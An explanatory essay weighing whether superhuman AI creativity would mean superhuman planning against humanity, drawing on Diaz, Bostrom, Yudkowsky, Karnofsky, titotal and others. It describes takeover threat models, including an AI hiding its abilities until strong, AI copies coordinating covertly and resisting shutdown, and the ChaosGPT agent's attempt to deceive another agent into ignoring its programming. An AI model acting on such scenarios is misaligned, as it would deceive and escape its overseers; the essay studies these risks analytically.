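# Whether superhuman creativity in AI would mean superhuman planning against humanity

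## The argument and its terms

People who study catastrophic risk from AI ask whether a highly creative AI system would also be a dangerous planner. AI programs already produce pictures, texts and designs faster than any person can. Some writers infer that a much more capable system could produce plans against humanity in the same way, including plans that nobody would guard against because no person would think of them. Others reply that choosing a good plan and carrying it out against resistance require different abilities from inventing one. Both sides usually have in mind a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, but their evidence has to come from the weaker systems that exist.

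Jesus Diaz, a screenwriter and producer, made the case for worry in the business magazine *Fast Company* in 2023. More than 1,000 researchers and technologists had just called for a halt to the training of large AI models, and Diaz thought that most of the disasters then under discussion were the wrong ones to fear. He called Skynet, the fictional computer that starts a nuclear war, childish and avoidable. What people can imagine, he wrote, they can also ward off, for instance with kill switches or early legislation. His fear was of the scenario that nobody has imagined. As a list of premises, his argument runs like this:

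1. Image generators such as Midjourney can produce a thousand solutions to a prompt in minutes, and no human would have thought of them.
2. An artificial general intelligence (AGI, for Diaz an AI that adapts and finds new solutions as a human does, with much more power and speed) bent on destroying humanity could do the same with plans, and produce millions of them.
3. People can ward off the dangers that they can imagine.
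4. Nobody can prevent a danger that nobody can imagine.
5. Therefore the great danger is the plan that nobody has imagined.

Premise 1 is about creativity. Premise 2 is about planning and also includes the motive, since Diaz simply supposes an AGI "focused on destroying us". Premises 3 and 4 are about defence.

The argument depends most on the step from pictures to plans. A picture is complete once it is on the screen, and anyone can say whether they like it, whereas a plan describes events that haven't happened yet, many of which depend on other people. Diaz offers the comparison with Midjourney without arguing that plans are like pictures in this respect, which may be true but needs support.

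His wording also shifts between two claims. He writes that no human could have thought of the pictures "by a simple matter of statistics and time", which sounds like a claim that there are too many for a person to get round to. But he writes that no human can conceive of the plans, even in nightmares. A person who would never have thought of a certain picture may still understand it at a glance, and the same could be true of a defender who meets an unfamiliar plan.

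Premise 4, on defence, does not follow from premise 3. Even if people could ward off every threat they imagined, they might also have some defence against threats they had not imagined. A smoke alarm, for example, works on fires whose cause nobody predicted. Diaz supports premise 4 mostly with the poor record of forecasting. Brian David Johnson, formerly chief futurist at Intel, told him that the further ahead people predict, the less accurate their predictions are and the less able they are to act on them. Diaz adds that in 1950, three years before Jonas Salk created a vaccine, futurists expected polio to be one of the great plagues of the 21st century. This is decent evidence that people forecast badly, but weaker evidence that they cannot prevent harms they do not foresee, because the surprise in the polio case was a good one.

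Premise 3 looks too generous. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) describe at length dangers that people can already imagine, such as engineered pandemics, and do not treat them as averted. They point out that quarantines and lockdowns did not stop COVID-19 from killing millions. But they share some of Diaz's worry about unimagined dangers. They write that their examples of malicious use are only the ones they can foresee, and that AI might help create dangerous technology that nobody can yet picture.

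Later in the same article, Diaz suggests that the most plausible scenario may be a slow decline in which AI outlives humanity, rather than a premeditated attack. No one plans anything in that scenario, so the five steps above do not apply to it.

### The motive

Creativity gives an AI system no reason to harm anyone, and no reason not to. Philosophers have examined the same issue in humans, through cases such as creative accounting that cheats investors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) sets out several responses. Paisley Livingston holds that a creative product only has to be an effective means to its intended end, whether that end is good, bad or indifferent. Berys Gaut holds that it has to be good of its kind, and a well-designed murder can be good as a murder without being good.

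The same neutrality turns up in software. In 2022, Hendrycks and colleagues recount, researchers took an AI system for designing medicines and changed it to reward toxicity, which it had previously penalised. Within six hours it had put forward 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. The program was as inventive as before, and people had given it a different target. (A candidate on a list is also still some way from a weapon, which is the other side's point in miniature.)

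So a hostile goal has to come from somewhere else. Diaz imagines a person supplying it. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss that possibility as malicious use. They separately discuss "rogue AIs", whose goals might drift, or which might seek power because it helps them achieve many other goals. The likelihood of either is a large subject of its own. The argument about planning assumes a harmful goal and is about what a system could do with it.

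### What creativity means

Psychologists usually define a creative idea or product as one that is both new and useful. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, calls some version of this by far the most common definition in the field. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set it out in "The Standard Definition of Creativity" (2012), which remains the most cited paper in the *Creativity Research Journal*, according to Kim and Runco in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*. Some authors replace "useful" with "effective", "fit" or "appropriate to the task at hand". The second condition is needed because, as Kant observed, there can be original nonsense. A random string of letters, for example, may be new but useful to nobody. In this report, "novelty" means newness alone.

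Alison Hills and Alexander Bird, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, reject the usefulness condition. They think an elaborate device can be creative even if it fails at the job its maker built it for. By their definition, an AI system could be extremely creative even if everything it produced failed. They may well be right about what the word means, but the standard definition is more helpful for a question about danger because it considers whether the thing works.

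"New" is also ambiguous. An idea can be new to the mind that has it or new in all of history. Diaz's argument requires the plan to be new to the people who would defend against it. If an AI system worked out for itself a trick that every security guard knows, it would be creative in the first sense, but the trick would not surprise the guards.

Margaret Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) divides creativity into three forms and holds that AI can model all of them, in some cases with impressive results. Combinational creativity joins old ideas in a new way, as in a horse with wings. The other two forms depend on what Boden calls a conceptual space, roughly a set of basic elements and the rules for combining them, such as the rules of chess or English grammar. Exploratory creativity finds something the rules already allowed but nobody had reached. Dickens explored what English grammar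 permits when he described Scrooge with seven adjectives in a row. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, as mathematicians did when they dropped one of Euclid's axioms and arrived at new geometries. Boden's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010) says of transformational creativity that a decisive enough change of thinking style makes possible ideas that were previously unthinkable.

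Diaz's unimaginable plan sounds like the transformational kind, but his evidence for it sounds like the other two. A fast machine that combines and explores could be expected to produce a thousand pictures from one prompt, more than any person has time for. The difference matters for defence because people could in principle have found a plan from an unexplored corner of a familiar space, and have perhaps partly defended against it without meaning to. A plan from a transformed space might look impossible until it happened. Even then, "unthinkable" in Boden's sense is relative to how a particular mind works at a particular time. Non-Euclidean geometry was once unthinkable in this sense, and it has long been taught to students.

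The difference between novelty and creativity becomes clear when researchers try to measure creativity. Most creativity tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. One of them, the Divergent Association Task, asks for ten nouns as different from each other as possible and scores the average distance in meaning between them. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) gave this test to several leading language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, and collected 500 answers per model at most settings. They also scored lists of nouns drawn at random from a lexical database. No family of models beat the random lists at any setting. Since drawing words at random is not creative, Nakajima and colleagues conclude that a test of novelty alone cannot distinguish creativity from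 noise. Their replacement test adds a cue word to which all ten nouns must relate.

### A thousand ways to cross a river

Suppose twenty hikers have to get across a river with their luggage before dark, and somebody asks a language model for a thousand ways to do it. The list would probably start with bridges, ferries and rafts. Further down it might include a zip line, waiting for the winter ice, or hiring a circus elephant, and later still a bridge knitted from the hikers' socks.

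The sock bridge may well be novel, but it is not creative by the standard definition because it would not hold. Waiting for the ice would work but would miss the deadline by months. Hiring an elephant might be a good idea near the right town, but it is not yet a plan because it leaves out where the elephant is, what it costs, how many trips it can make before dark and who stays behind with the luggage.

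Psychologists make a similar distinction within creative thought. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science separates idea generation, which searches memory and recombines what it finds, from idea evaluation, which checks whether the ideas are new and effective. In the party example, generation produced the thousand suggestions, and evaluation would reject the socks.

Strategic planning requires still more. It means choosing a course of action towards a distant goal and revising it as other parties respond. A ferryman who sees twenty tired people at sunset may triple his price, and a party that had counted on the ferry must then bargain or go elsewhere. Execution means carrying out the plan, which includes noticing and repairing what goes wrong, such as seeing that the raft is taking on water while there is still time to turn back. A long list of ideas supplies neither planning nor execution,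 though Diaz is right that a longer list is more likely to include a good idea and gives the party more to fall back on when the ferry is too expensive.

### ChaosGPT

Diaz had a current example of an AI system with a destructive goal. On 30 March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, an open-source program that turns a language model into an agent, an AI system that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. About a week later a user posted a video of a modified version called ChaosGPT. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the program ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and could browse the web, save files, run code and talk to other GPT agents. The user gave it the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" with the goals of destroying humanity, dominating the world, spreading chaos, manipulating people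 and becoming immortal. It ran in "continuous mode", which let it keep working without waiting for further commands.

Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) describes the video step by step. ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons and settled on the Tsar Bomba, the nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then planned to tweet about the bomb to attract followers. According to The Decoder, its printed reasoning was that such a weapon required power, and that it could gain power by legally manipulating people on Twitter. It also assigned a second agent to research weapons. When that agent replied that it was focused only on peace, ChaosGPT made a plan to deceive it into ignoring its programming. The deception failed, and ChaosGPT went back to searching by itself. When Vice published the article, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world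 had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

Diaz reported some weeks later that the program's latest tactic was to gather human followers who would act for it in the physical world. He did not think the program could succeed, given its limited abilities and resources, but he treated the attempt as an early sign of what a stronger version might try.

If anything, ChaosGPT lacked ideas as well as means. It looked up the biggest bomb, which is about the first thing a person would think of, and its recruitment scheme failed at the first refusal. But this was one user's demonstration on a 2023 model, so it tells us little about present systems. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, now runs on GPT-6 Astra, several generations after GPT-3.5. The episode is more informative about motive, because someone gave an agent this goal within about a week of the tool's release.

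### Where the two sides part

Someone could accept all these definitions, grant the hostile goal, and still be undecided about Diaz's conclusion. The disagreement comes down to four points:

- How varied AI-generated plans are. A thousand outputs might be a thousand ideas, or a few ideas in a thousand wordings, and the comparison with Midjourney needs real variety.
- Whether anyone, the AI system included, can recognise the good plans before trying them. Mathematics has verifiers, cheap and reliable checks of whether a proposed solution works, such as proof checkers. It is hard to see what would play that part for a plan that depends on how people react.
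- How well AI agents carry long plans through, above all in open-ended environments: settings without a fixed list of moves or a single right answer, where feedback is late or noisy.
- Whether people could stop a plan that they had not foreseen, once it was under way.

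## The case that superhuman AI would out-plan humanity

Philosophers and AI researchers had argued for years before Diaz that a superintelligence would out-plan people. They rely less than he does on the number of plans a machine could produce. They argue mostly that a system far more intelligent than any human would have better judgement and so choose better plans, and that people might not recognise those plans as good even while watching them unfold.

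### Strategising as a superpower

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether a superintelligent agent that wanted to take control of the world could do so. He begins by setting aside IQ as a measure. Even if we knew that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, he writes, we would have no idea what it could do, because it might be a bundle of special-purpose programs that solve intelligence-test questions and do little else.

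Bostrom lists six tasks that would matter to an agent seeking power, and says a system that excels enough at one of them has the corresponding "superpower". The six are intelligence amplification (improving AI systems, including itself), strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Creativity is not one of the six, though several of them would need it. Strategising covers planning, forecasting, setting priorities and analysis to reach a distant goal, and one of its uses is overcoming intelligent opposition. Defined this way, strategising already includes choosing and revising ideas as well as listing them.

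*Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, explains that he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A system with the strategising superpower would therefore out-plan humanity more or less by definition, and the real dispute is over whether anyone could build one.

Bostrom argues that a system with one superpower could use it to get the others. A system that was good at AI research could write itself new abilities, including the political and social skills that people tend to assume computers lack. A system that could only strategise might take a longer route, by getting human engineers to choose to work on making it more intelligent. If this is right, a powerful system's lack of some important skill is not very reassuring, because the gap may be temporary. Bostrom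 applies the same reasoning to the lack of a body: "A superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands."

In Bostrom's account of a takeover, a system hides its abilities while it is weak and acts openly once it no longer needs secrecy. He assumes that it would not adopt a plan so stupid that people today could foresee its failure. He also regards any scenario that humans write down as a lower bound, since a superintelligence would probably think of something better. Diaz's fear of a plan that no one has imagined is similar. But Bostrom remarks that one scenario, which he borrows from another writer, shows only human strategic ability, because a human invented it. The system in that scenario wins through technology that people could not have developed, but people can follow the outline of its plan.

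The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted by the reading-group guide, doubts the premise that much more intelligence brings much more power. Bostrom starts by observing that slightly better mental faculties made humans dominant over other animals. Davis answers that much larger increases in brain size before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggests that a superintelligence might compare to us as an elephant does to a mouse, rather than as a human does to a mouse.

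The usual reply is that people do dominate animals through intelligence, in ways the animals cannot follow. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a popular introduction from 2016 based loosely on Bostrom's book, gives the example of lions, which are stronger and faster than people but are kept in zoos by them. It also says that a single human with no tools would be torn to pieces among lions, but that a superintelligence would not be in that position because it could use the whole of human civilisation. This seems to me an incomplete answer, since that civilisation would also be its opponent.

 

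### Knowing who will win

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argues that we can be confident a superintelligence would win even if we can't predict what it would do. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he uses Garry Kasparov's chess as an example. Yudkowsky cannot predict Kasparov's next move. If he tried, he would look for the best move with his own modest skill, and he would make the same guess for a weaker grandmaster in the same position. Believing that Kasparov is the better player therefore helps him predict the game's likely outcome, though not the next move.

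His everyday example is a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city. He doesn't know whether the friend will turn left or right at each junction, but he is sure enough of arriving that he gets into the car. For this to work, he says, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city.

Surprise alone would not justify the same confidence, because an unexpected move is a bad sign only if you already have reason to think your opponent is strong. In *Expected creative surprises*, Yudkowsky writes that the more a superior player's move surprises him, the surer he becomes that he will lose. A commenter points out that an opponent who moves at random is also surprising, but loses. Yudkowsky himself imagines a program that picks each move at random, using the probabilities he would assign to Kasparov's possible moves. He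 would find the program as hard to predict as Kasparov, but it would play much worse because it would sometimes pick a terrible move.

Kasparov's long record of won games is the reason to think he is the stronger player. No AI system has a comparable record of getting its way against the whole of humanity, so the argument has to assume that the AI is stronger. It is a good argument about what to expect if a system is stronger in the relevant sense, but it cannot establish that any system is, or soon will be.

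Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, put the case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare people today to an Aztec soldier watching the first Spanish ships arrive. He might guess that the strangers have better weapons, but not that they have a stick that kills whoever they point it at. They also tell one extinction story in detail, about an AI called Sable, and warn that real events would not follow it.

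The Aztec comparison fairly illustrates how an opponent's technology can be outside anyone's experience, but the Aztecs lost only partly because of weapons they could not have imagined. The Spanish also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population.

### Move 37

The best-known example of an AI move that people would not have made comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones and try to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. Before the match, experts had found errors in the program's earlier games against the European champion Fan Hui, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, and the secretary-general of the International Go Federation gave the two sides equal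 chances.

The move came in the second game, on 10 March, when AlphaGo made "a number of creative moves that surprised the expert commentators", according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side nearer the centre of the board. Shoulder hits are common, but AlphaGo played this one on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn that this is too high so early in a game, because it lets the opponent take solid territory underneath.

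Accounts differ slightly on how quickly experts recognized the quality of the move. RealKM's *How Google's AlphaGo beat a Go world champion* describes its cleverness as "immediately apparent", whereas Prisco (2016), in *The Machine Wins 4-1*, writes that experts questioned the move before they praised it. Fan Hui's experience fits the second account better. He had been advising the AlphaGo team for months, but was unsure what to make of the move at first. After about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones AlphaGo had already played, and he called it beautiful and "not a human move". Lee left the room, came back to play his reply, and resigned after 211 moves.

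AlphaGo could find move 37 because it did more than imitate people. One part of the program had learned from human games to estimate how likely a person was to play each move. It gave move 37 a one in ten thousand chance, a figure that a Google Arts & Culture exhibit about the match also reports. A program that only copied people would almost never have played it. But AlphaGo had also learned, from millions of games against itself, to estimate who was likely to win from a given position. When it looked ahead from move 37, it judged the resulting positions good enough to outweigh the low odds that a human would play there.

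By the previous section's distinction, the program's ability to evaluate the move made it creative and not merely novel. A Go board has many other points where no professional would play, and nearly all of them are bad.

Yudkowsky (2016) argues in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that AlphaGo played to maximise its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. Human players usually build up a visible lead, so professional commentators looked for one, saw a roughly even board, and mistook some strong moves for errors. Lee Sedol's chances may have been shrinking the whole time.

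Yudkowsky distinguishes two reasons why people might fail to foresee a system's plan. The system may consider more possibilities than people have time for, or people may lack the knowledge to see why the plan would work, even if they were shown it. He imagines that someone in the 11th century who found the design for an air conditioner would throw it away as meaningless, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects heat. Diaz's case depends on the second reason, and Yudkowsky gives an argument for it that Diaz does not.

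Move 37 is a fairly weak example of that second kind, however, because Fan Hui understood it, at least in outline, in about ten seconds. A defender who can catch up that quickly has lost some time but can still respond.

Yudkowsky wrote his account while AlphaGo was winning the third game. After Lee won the fourth, Yudkowsky added a note that AlphaGo's loss at least partly invalidated what he had said. He concluded that some of AlphaGo's strange moves were too clever for people to understand and a few really were stupid. He thinks chess programs, which had been far beyond human players for years, support his general points better.

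### Where Go misleads

Go has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. A plan against humanity would have to work even though other parties hide information and can change the rules, for instance by disconnecting a computer. Yudkowsky grants that Go is much less rich than the real world and that people understand its laws completely. He argues that this strengthens his case, because if a superhuman player can baffle experts on a small board with known rules, it should be able to baffle them far more in a setting they understand poorly, such as the human mind.

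A superintelligence could plausibly surprise us in a setting richer than Go, but AlphaGo's surprising moves were good because it had learned which strange moves paid off from millions of practice games, each with a definite winner. Nobody can run the world's reaction to a plan a million times and count the wins. A superintelligence might get around this with very good simulations or a deep understanding of people, but AlphaGo is no evidence that it could, because AlphaGo never had to plan without that kind of practice.

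The starting position also matters. Both Go players begin with an empty board. In a conflict between people and an AI system, people would start with control of the armies, the power stations and the data centres that the system runs on. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo might have beaten Lee even after giving him a one-stone head start. Skill can make up for only a limited handicap, and nobody knows how large a handicap the human head start would be.

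Games do strongly suggest that pooling human effort may not close a large gap in skill. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that taught itself chess without studying human games. The writer would bet their life savings that AlphaZero would win a hundred games before the humans won one, even if all the world's grandmasters worked together on a single move each day. Nobody has tried it, but few chess players would bet on the humans.

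Still, AlphaZero has this advantage only on the board. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice cannot imagine every move a strong chess program might play, but knows it will not knock over the board. A general system would have no such boundary, which is why people worry about it, and also why success at a board game is a poor guide to how well it would perform.

### One ability or several

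Diaz seems to assume that the same talent produces both pictures and plans. One could defend this by arguing that creativity and planning draw on one general capability. In that case, a system with superhuman creativity would probably be a superhuman planner too, and progress in one would be a warning of progress in the other.

Bostrom suspects that building a machine with any one of the superpowers he describes would be as hard as building a generally intelligent one. An AI that designed new technology, for example, might also have to understand what its users wanted, deal with unexpected faults and obtain materials. But he thinks a specialised engineering system could conceivably have the technology research superpower and no other skills.

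In humans, intelligence and creativity are modestly correlated. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig et al., 2021) combined 849 correlations from 112 studies with more than 34,000 participants and found an overall correlation of 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both traits follow a bell curve, someone in the top half for intelligence has about a 58% chance of also being in the top half for divergent thinking, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation rose as high as 0.37 under some conditions, such as when researchers told participants to be creative and scored their answers for originality.

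This counts against the idea that creativity and intelligence are the same thing, but it is weaker evidence against the common-ability argument than it appears. Among professional basketball players, height may be a poor predictor of who scores most, yet a team of six-year-olds would lose to any of them. Similarly, differences in intelligence between people could be too small to show what a very large increase would do. Divergent thinking is also only one part of creativity, and the study did not measure strategic planning.

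The evidence for AI systems is more direct. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI compared many language models' scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others, even in different subjects, so a single dimension accounted for much of the variation. A second, smaller dimension distinguished models that were good at agent tasks but relatively weak at vision and mathematics, a profile typical of Anthropic's Claude models.

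The first dimension looks like the general capability that the argument needs, but it could also come from the way models are developed. Newer language models are usually trained with more computing power and data than older ones, and their developers work on many skills at once. Scores would then rise together even if the skills had little to do with each other, just as primary school children with bigger feet know more words because they are older. Most benchmarks also have answers that somebody can check, so their scores may be weak evidence of the ability to plan against an opponent.

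Critics reply that AI abilities are uneven in a way that human abilities are not. A person who can beat a world champion at Go can also buy a train ticket, which AlphaGo could not. Language models are much more general than AlphaGo, but Epoch's second dimension suggests that their abilities are uneven too. Training may make them more so, because models are easiest to improve at tasks where results can be checked automatically, and strategic planning does not seem to be one of those tasks.

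A large advance in AI creativity would be some reason to expect better planning, mostly because both depend on the same models and investment. But it would not show how much planning had improved, because a system could become far better at producing ideas while its ability to choose among them improved much more slowly, or the other way round.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them, so the danger does not depend on superhuman intelligence. He argues this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, after summarizing the superpowers Bostrom describes. He leaves aside why AI systems would want to defeat humanity and supposes that they coordinate with each other to do so.

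Karnofsky takes his numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In his scenario, a company trains the first AI able to do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer around 2036. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used for training could afterwards run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

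The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware, and they could research how to run more copies on the hardware they had. Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks most people would find that alarming without first asking whether anyone on the planet was a genius.

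If Karnofsky is right, AI could defeat humanity without superhuman creativity. Diaz's argument requires a plan that nobody can imagine, whereas in Karnofsky's scenario people could know roughly what was coming and still lose, just as a small army may know how a large one will beat it. Evidence that AI systems lack originality would then be little comfort. The things to watch would be how many copies are running, what they have access to, and whether they can work together without people noticing.

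One objection is that people would see warning signs. Karnofsky replies that revolutions have warning signs too, and that people can still quickly start fighting once they see a chance of success. Another objection is that many companies and governments with their own AI systems would keep each other in check. He replies that this does not help if the systems side with each other against people. That is a large assumption, because systems from rival developers might have different goals, and some might report the others.

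His figures also depend on how much more computing power it takes to train a model than to run it. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, which takes more computing power per task, so the amount used to train a model might run fewer workers than he calculated. Even a hundredth of his estimate would be several million workers, which is still a very large organisation.

The hardest objection is that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but thinks a large population of them would probably find some way to protect itself, which he sketches in an appendix he describes as speculative. Much of the argument depends on this step, and a large population would not be enough by itself. Bostrom says that a large collective of human-like minds might have the economic productivity superpower and still lack the strategising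 one. Millions of copies would have to agree on when to act, stay hidden until then, and recover when something went wrong, while people tried to stop them. None of these tasks requires brilliance, but together they require competent planning and execution on an enormous scale.

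## The case that inventing plans is not succeeding with them

Several writers think Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky expect too much from intelligence. These critics mostly accept that an AI system could be very clever, but argue that its plans could still fail because they would depend on physics, untested technology, competitors and people who don't do as they are told.

### Prediction

A plan is partly a set of predictions, so a limit on prediction may also be a limit on planning. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that some limits on prediction hold at any level of intelligence. The superintelligence they imagine can have any amount of memory and computing power, as long as it obeys the laws of physics. It might still do little better than people at some tasks, either because people already do them almost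 perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or because they are too hard for even a superintelligence to do well. Heninger and Johnson focus on the second kind.

Heninger and Johnson's main examples are chaotic systems, in which a small uncertainty about the present grows exponentially until a forecaster knows almost nothing about what the system is doing. They put the useful limit of weather simulations at about ten days. Beyond that, a forecaster does better by looking up the place's usual weather.

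In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) simplifies the pinball table to three round disks arranged in a triangle on a frictionless flat surface, and asks how long a player could keep a ball bouncing between them. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm.

Suppose the ball is off its intended path by a tiny sideways distance d. Because the disk is curved, the ball meets the surface at an angle that is wrong by at least d/R. The bounce doubles that error, so the ball leaves in a direction that is wrong by at least 2d/R. It then travels at least the distance L to the next disk, and arrives there off its path by at least 2L/R times d. With Heninger's numbers, 2L/R is 5, so each bounce makes the error at least five times larger:

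error after N bounces ≥ 5ᴺ × error at the start

If the error starts at the width of an atom, roughly 10⁻¹⁰ metres, it grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or about 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball aimed at the middle of one might miss it. Heninger adds that quantum mechanics rules out starting with a much smaller error, because fixing the ball's position more exactly would make its velocity less certain.

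The formula also shows how little a player gains from extra precision. Someone who could place the ball to within a millimetre would lose track of it after two bounces. Placing it to within the width of an atom, which is ten million times more precise, would let them follow it for only ten more bounces.

Heninger and Johnson don't conclude that intelligence is useless in a chaotic world. Forecasters can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they cannot predict its path, and a superintelligence might be better at this than people. They also think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. They say the question of how much human behaviour this affects is partly unsolved.

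The best reply starts from Heninger's own observation that professional pinball players avoid the part of the table where nobody can predict the ball. They score well by catching the ball on the flippers and sending it up a ramp that brings it back to them. One critic on the forum LessWrong objects that Heninger's calculation in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* describes a ball that nobody touches after the launch, and so involves no skill. A player who can keep correcting the ball's path has much less need to predict it. The critic's other example is the tokamak, a type of experimental fusion reactor. The hot plasma inside is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but fast, not very smart control systems hold it in place.

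*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues more generally that if chaos prevented successful planning, it would prevent human planning too, yet people carry out long plans. Chaos would protect humanity only if people had already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, leaving few for a superintelligence to find, and nobody has shown that they have.

These replies count against the idea that chaos sets a low limit on what a planner can achieve. But to correct course, the planner has to keep watching and acting. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* notes that a controller who loses contact with a chaotic system can no longer direct it. The commenter also thinks that other agents who react quickly could cancel out a small push, even if they were much less intelligent. So chaos is a serious problem for a plan left to run on its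 own, unless the plan depends only on things that are easy to predict. Constant steering can cope with chaos, but it gives people more chances to notice the plan.

### Experiment

Some plans depend on technology that doesn't exist yet, so the planner first has to find out how to make it work. The forum writer titotal, who works in computational physics, argues that even a superintelligence would often have to do this by trial and error. An AI system can look up the laws of physics, but working out what they imply for a particular object is much harder and may take longer than anyone has.

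The example comes from titotal's own field. The band gap of a material is the range of energies that its electrons cannot have, and it determines such things as the colour of an LED. In theory, a physicist can calculate it by solving one equation, but that equation has to describe every electron in relation to every other. For a salt crystal with 28 electrons, and only ten positions along each of the three dimensions, this takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the universe.

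Physicists therefore use approximations. A quick one that titotal describes often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. A much better one was still wrong by 8% for diamond, which has an extremely simple structure. The better method also becomes slow very quickly as the number of electrons grows. These are titotal's rough figures for a supercomputer with 128 cores:

| Electrons | Quick method | Better method |
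|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A superintelligence might find better approximations. Machine learning may help, and titotal is more hopeful about quantum computers, at least in the long run. But some of what a planner needs to know may still take too long to calculate.

Sometimes the planner lacks the information it needs. In another of titotal's examples, an AI system chats with an employee for a week and then has one chance to guess a password. It finds a note saying that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. But a stranger named the cat 20 years ago, and nothing in the chat bears on what names that stranger liked for cats.

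titotal applies all this to a takeover scenario of Yudkowsky's that relies on microscopic machines nobody has ever built. It has five steps, and titotal thinks an AI system could easily work out only the first in advance, which is to deceive a few people for a short time. The chance that at least one step would need experiments is, in titotal's estimate, above 99%. That is a very confident number for what titotal also calls guesses and impressions, partly about fields outside computational physics.

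Experiments would slow the plan down, since someone has to find a building, hire staff and invent a cover story. The system could also make mistakes in them, some of which it might not be able to undo. Most importantly, people might notice the experiments. Takeover plans tend to rely on secrecy, and titotal suggests that watching for experiments by AI systems could be a valuable safety measure.

If new technology needs risky trials, a capable planner could choose a different plan. It has reason to prefer methods that already work, and people have already tested many of them. Karnofsky's scenario, for instance, begins with AI systems earning money and renting computers. titotal more or less accepts this, doubting that a real AI system would choose the microscopic machines and saying that the argument does not show world domination to be impossible.

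Plans also rarely need exact answers. Nobody can calculate where every brick will land when a crew demolishes a chimney, but the crew can be fairly sure the chimney will fall. A delay of several months helps people only if somebody is looking for the experiments.

titotal's argument is strong against plans that need an untested invention to work the first time, but much weaker against plans made from familiar parts. Such plans are a problem for Diaz too, because a planner that uses only familiar parts gives up some of the strangeness that was supposed to make its plan impossible to prevent. It may combine the parts in a way nobody expects, but people have seen them before and have defences against some of them.

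### Long-term strategy

In 2022, computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that intelligence gives less of an advantage in long-term strategy than in short-term work. They distinguished the two mainly by how soon anyone can judge the result. An engineer can test a bridge design before the bridge is built, and a reader can evaluate a scientific paper as soon as it is finished. But nobody can be confident about a company's strategy for the next decade until the company has tried it.

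Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people in many technical and creative fields, including software engineering and hacking. They accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build an AI system able to make plans lasting years. But they doubt that it would be much better at long-term planning than people, because such plans depend on many other agents who are hard to predict. They think that beyond a certain point, the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

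Barak and Edelman think chess is different. A program may sacrifice its queen because it has an answer to every possible reply, and to every reply after that. The only explanation of why the move is good may be an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. They see little evidence that plans like this are useful in the real world, where something unexpected usually happens before anyone gets far into the plan.

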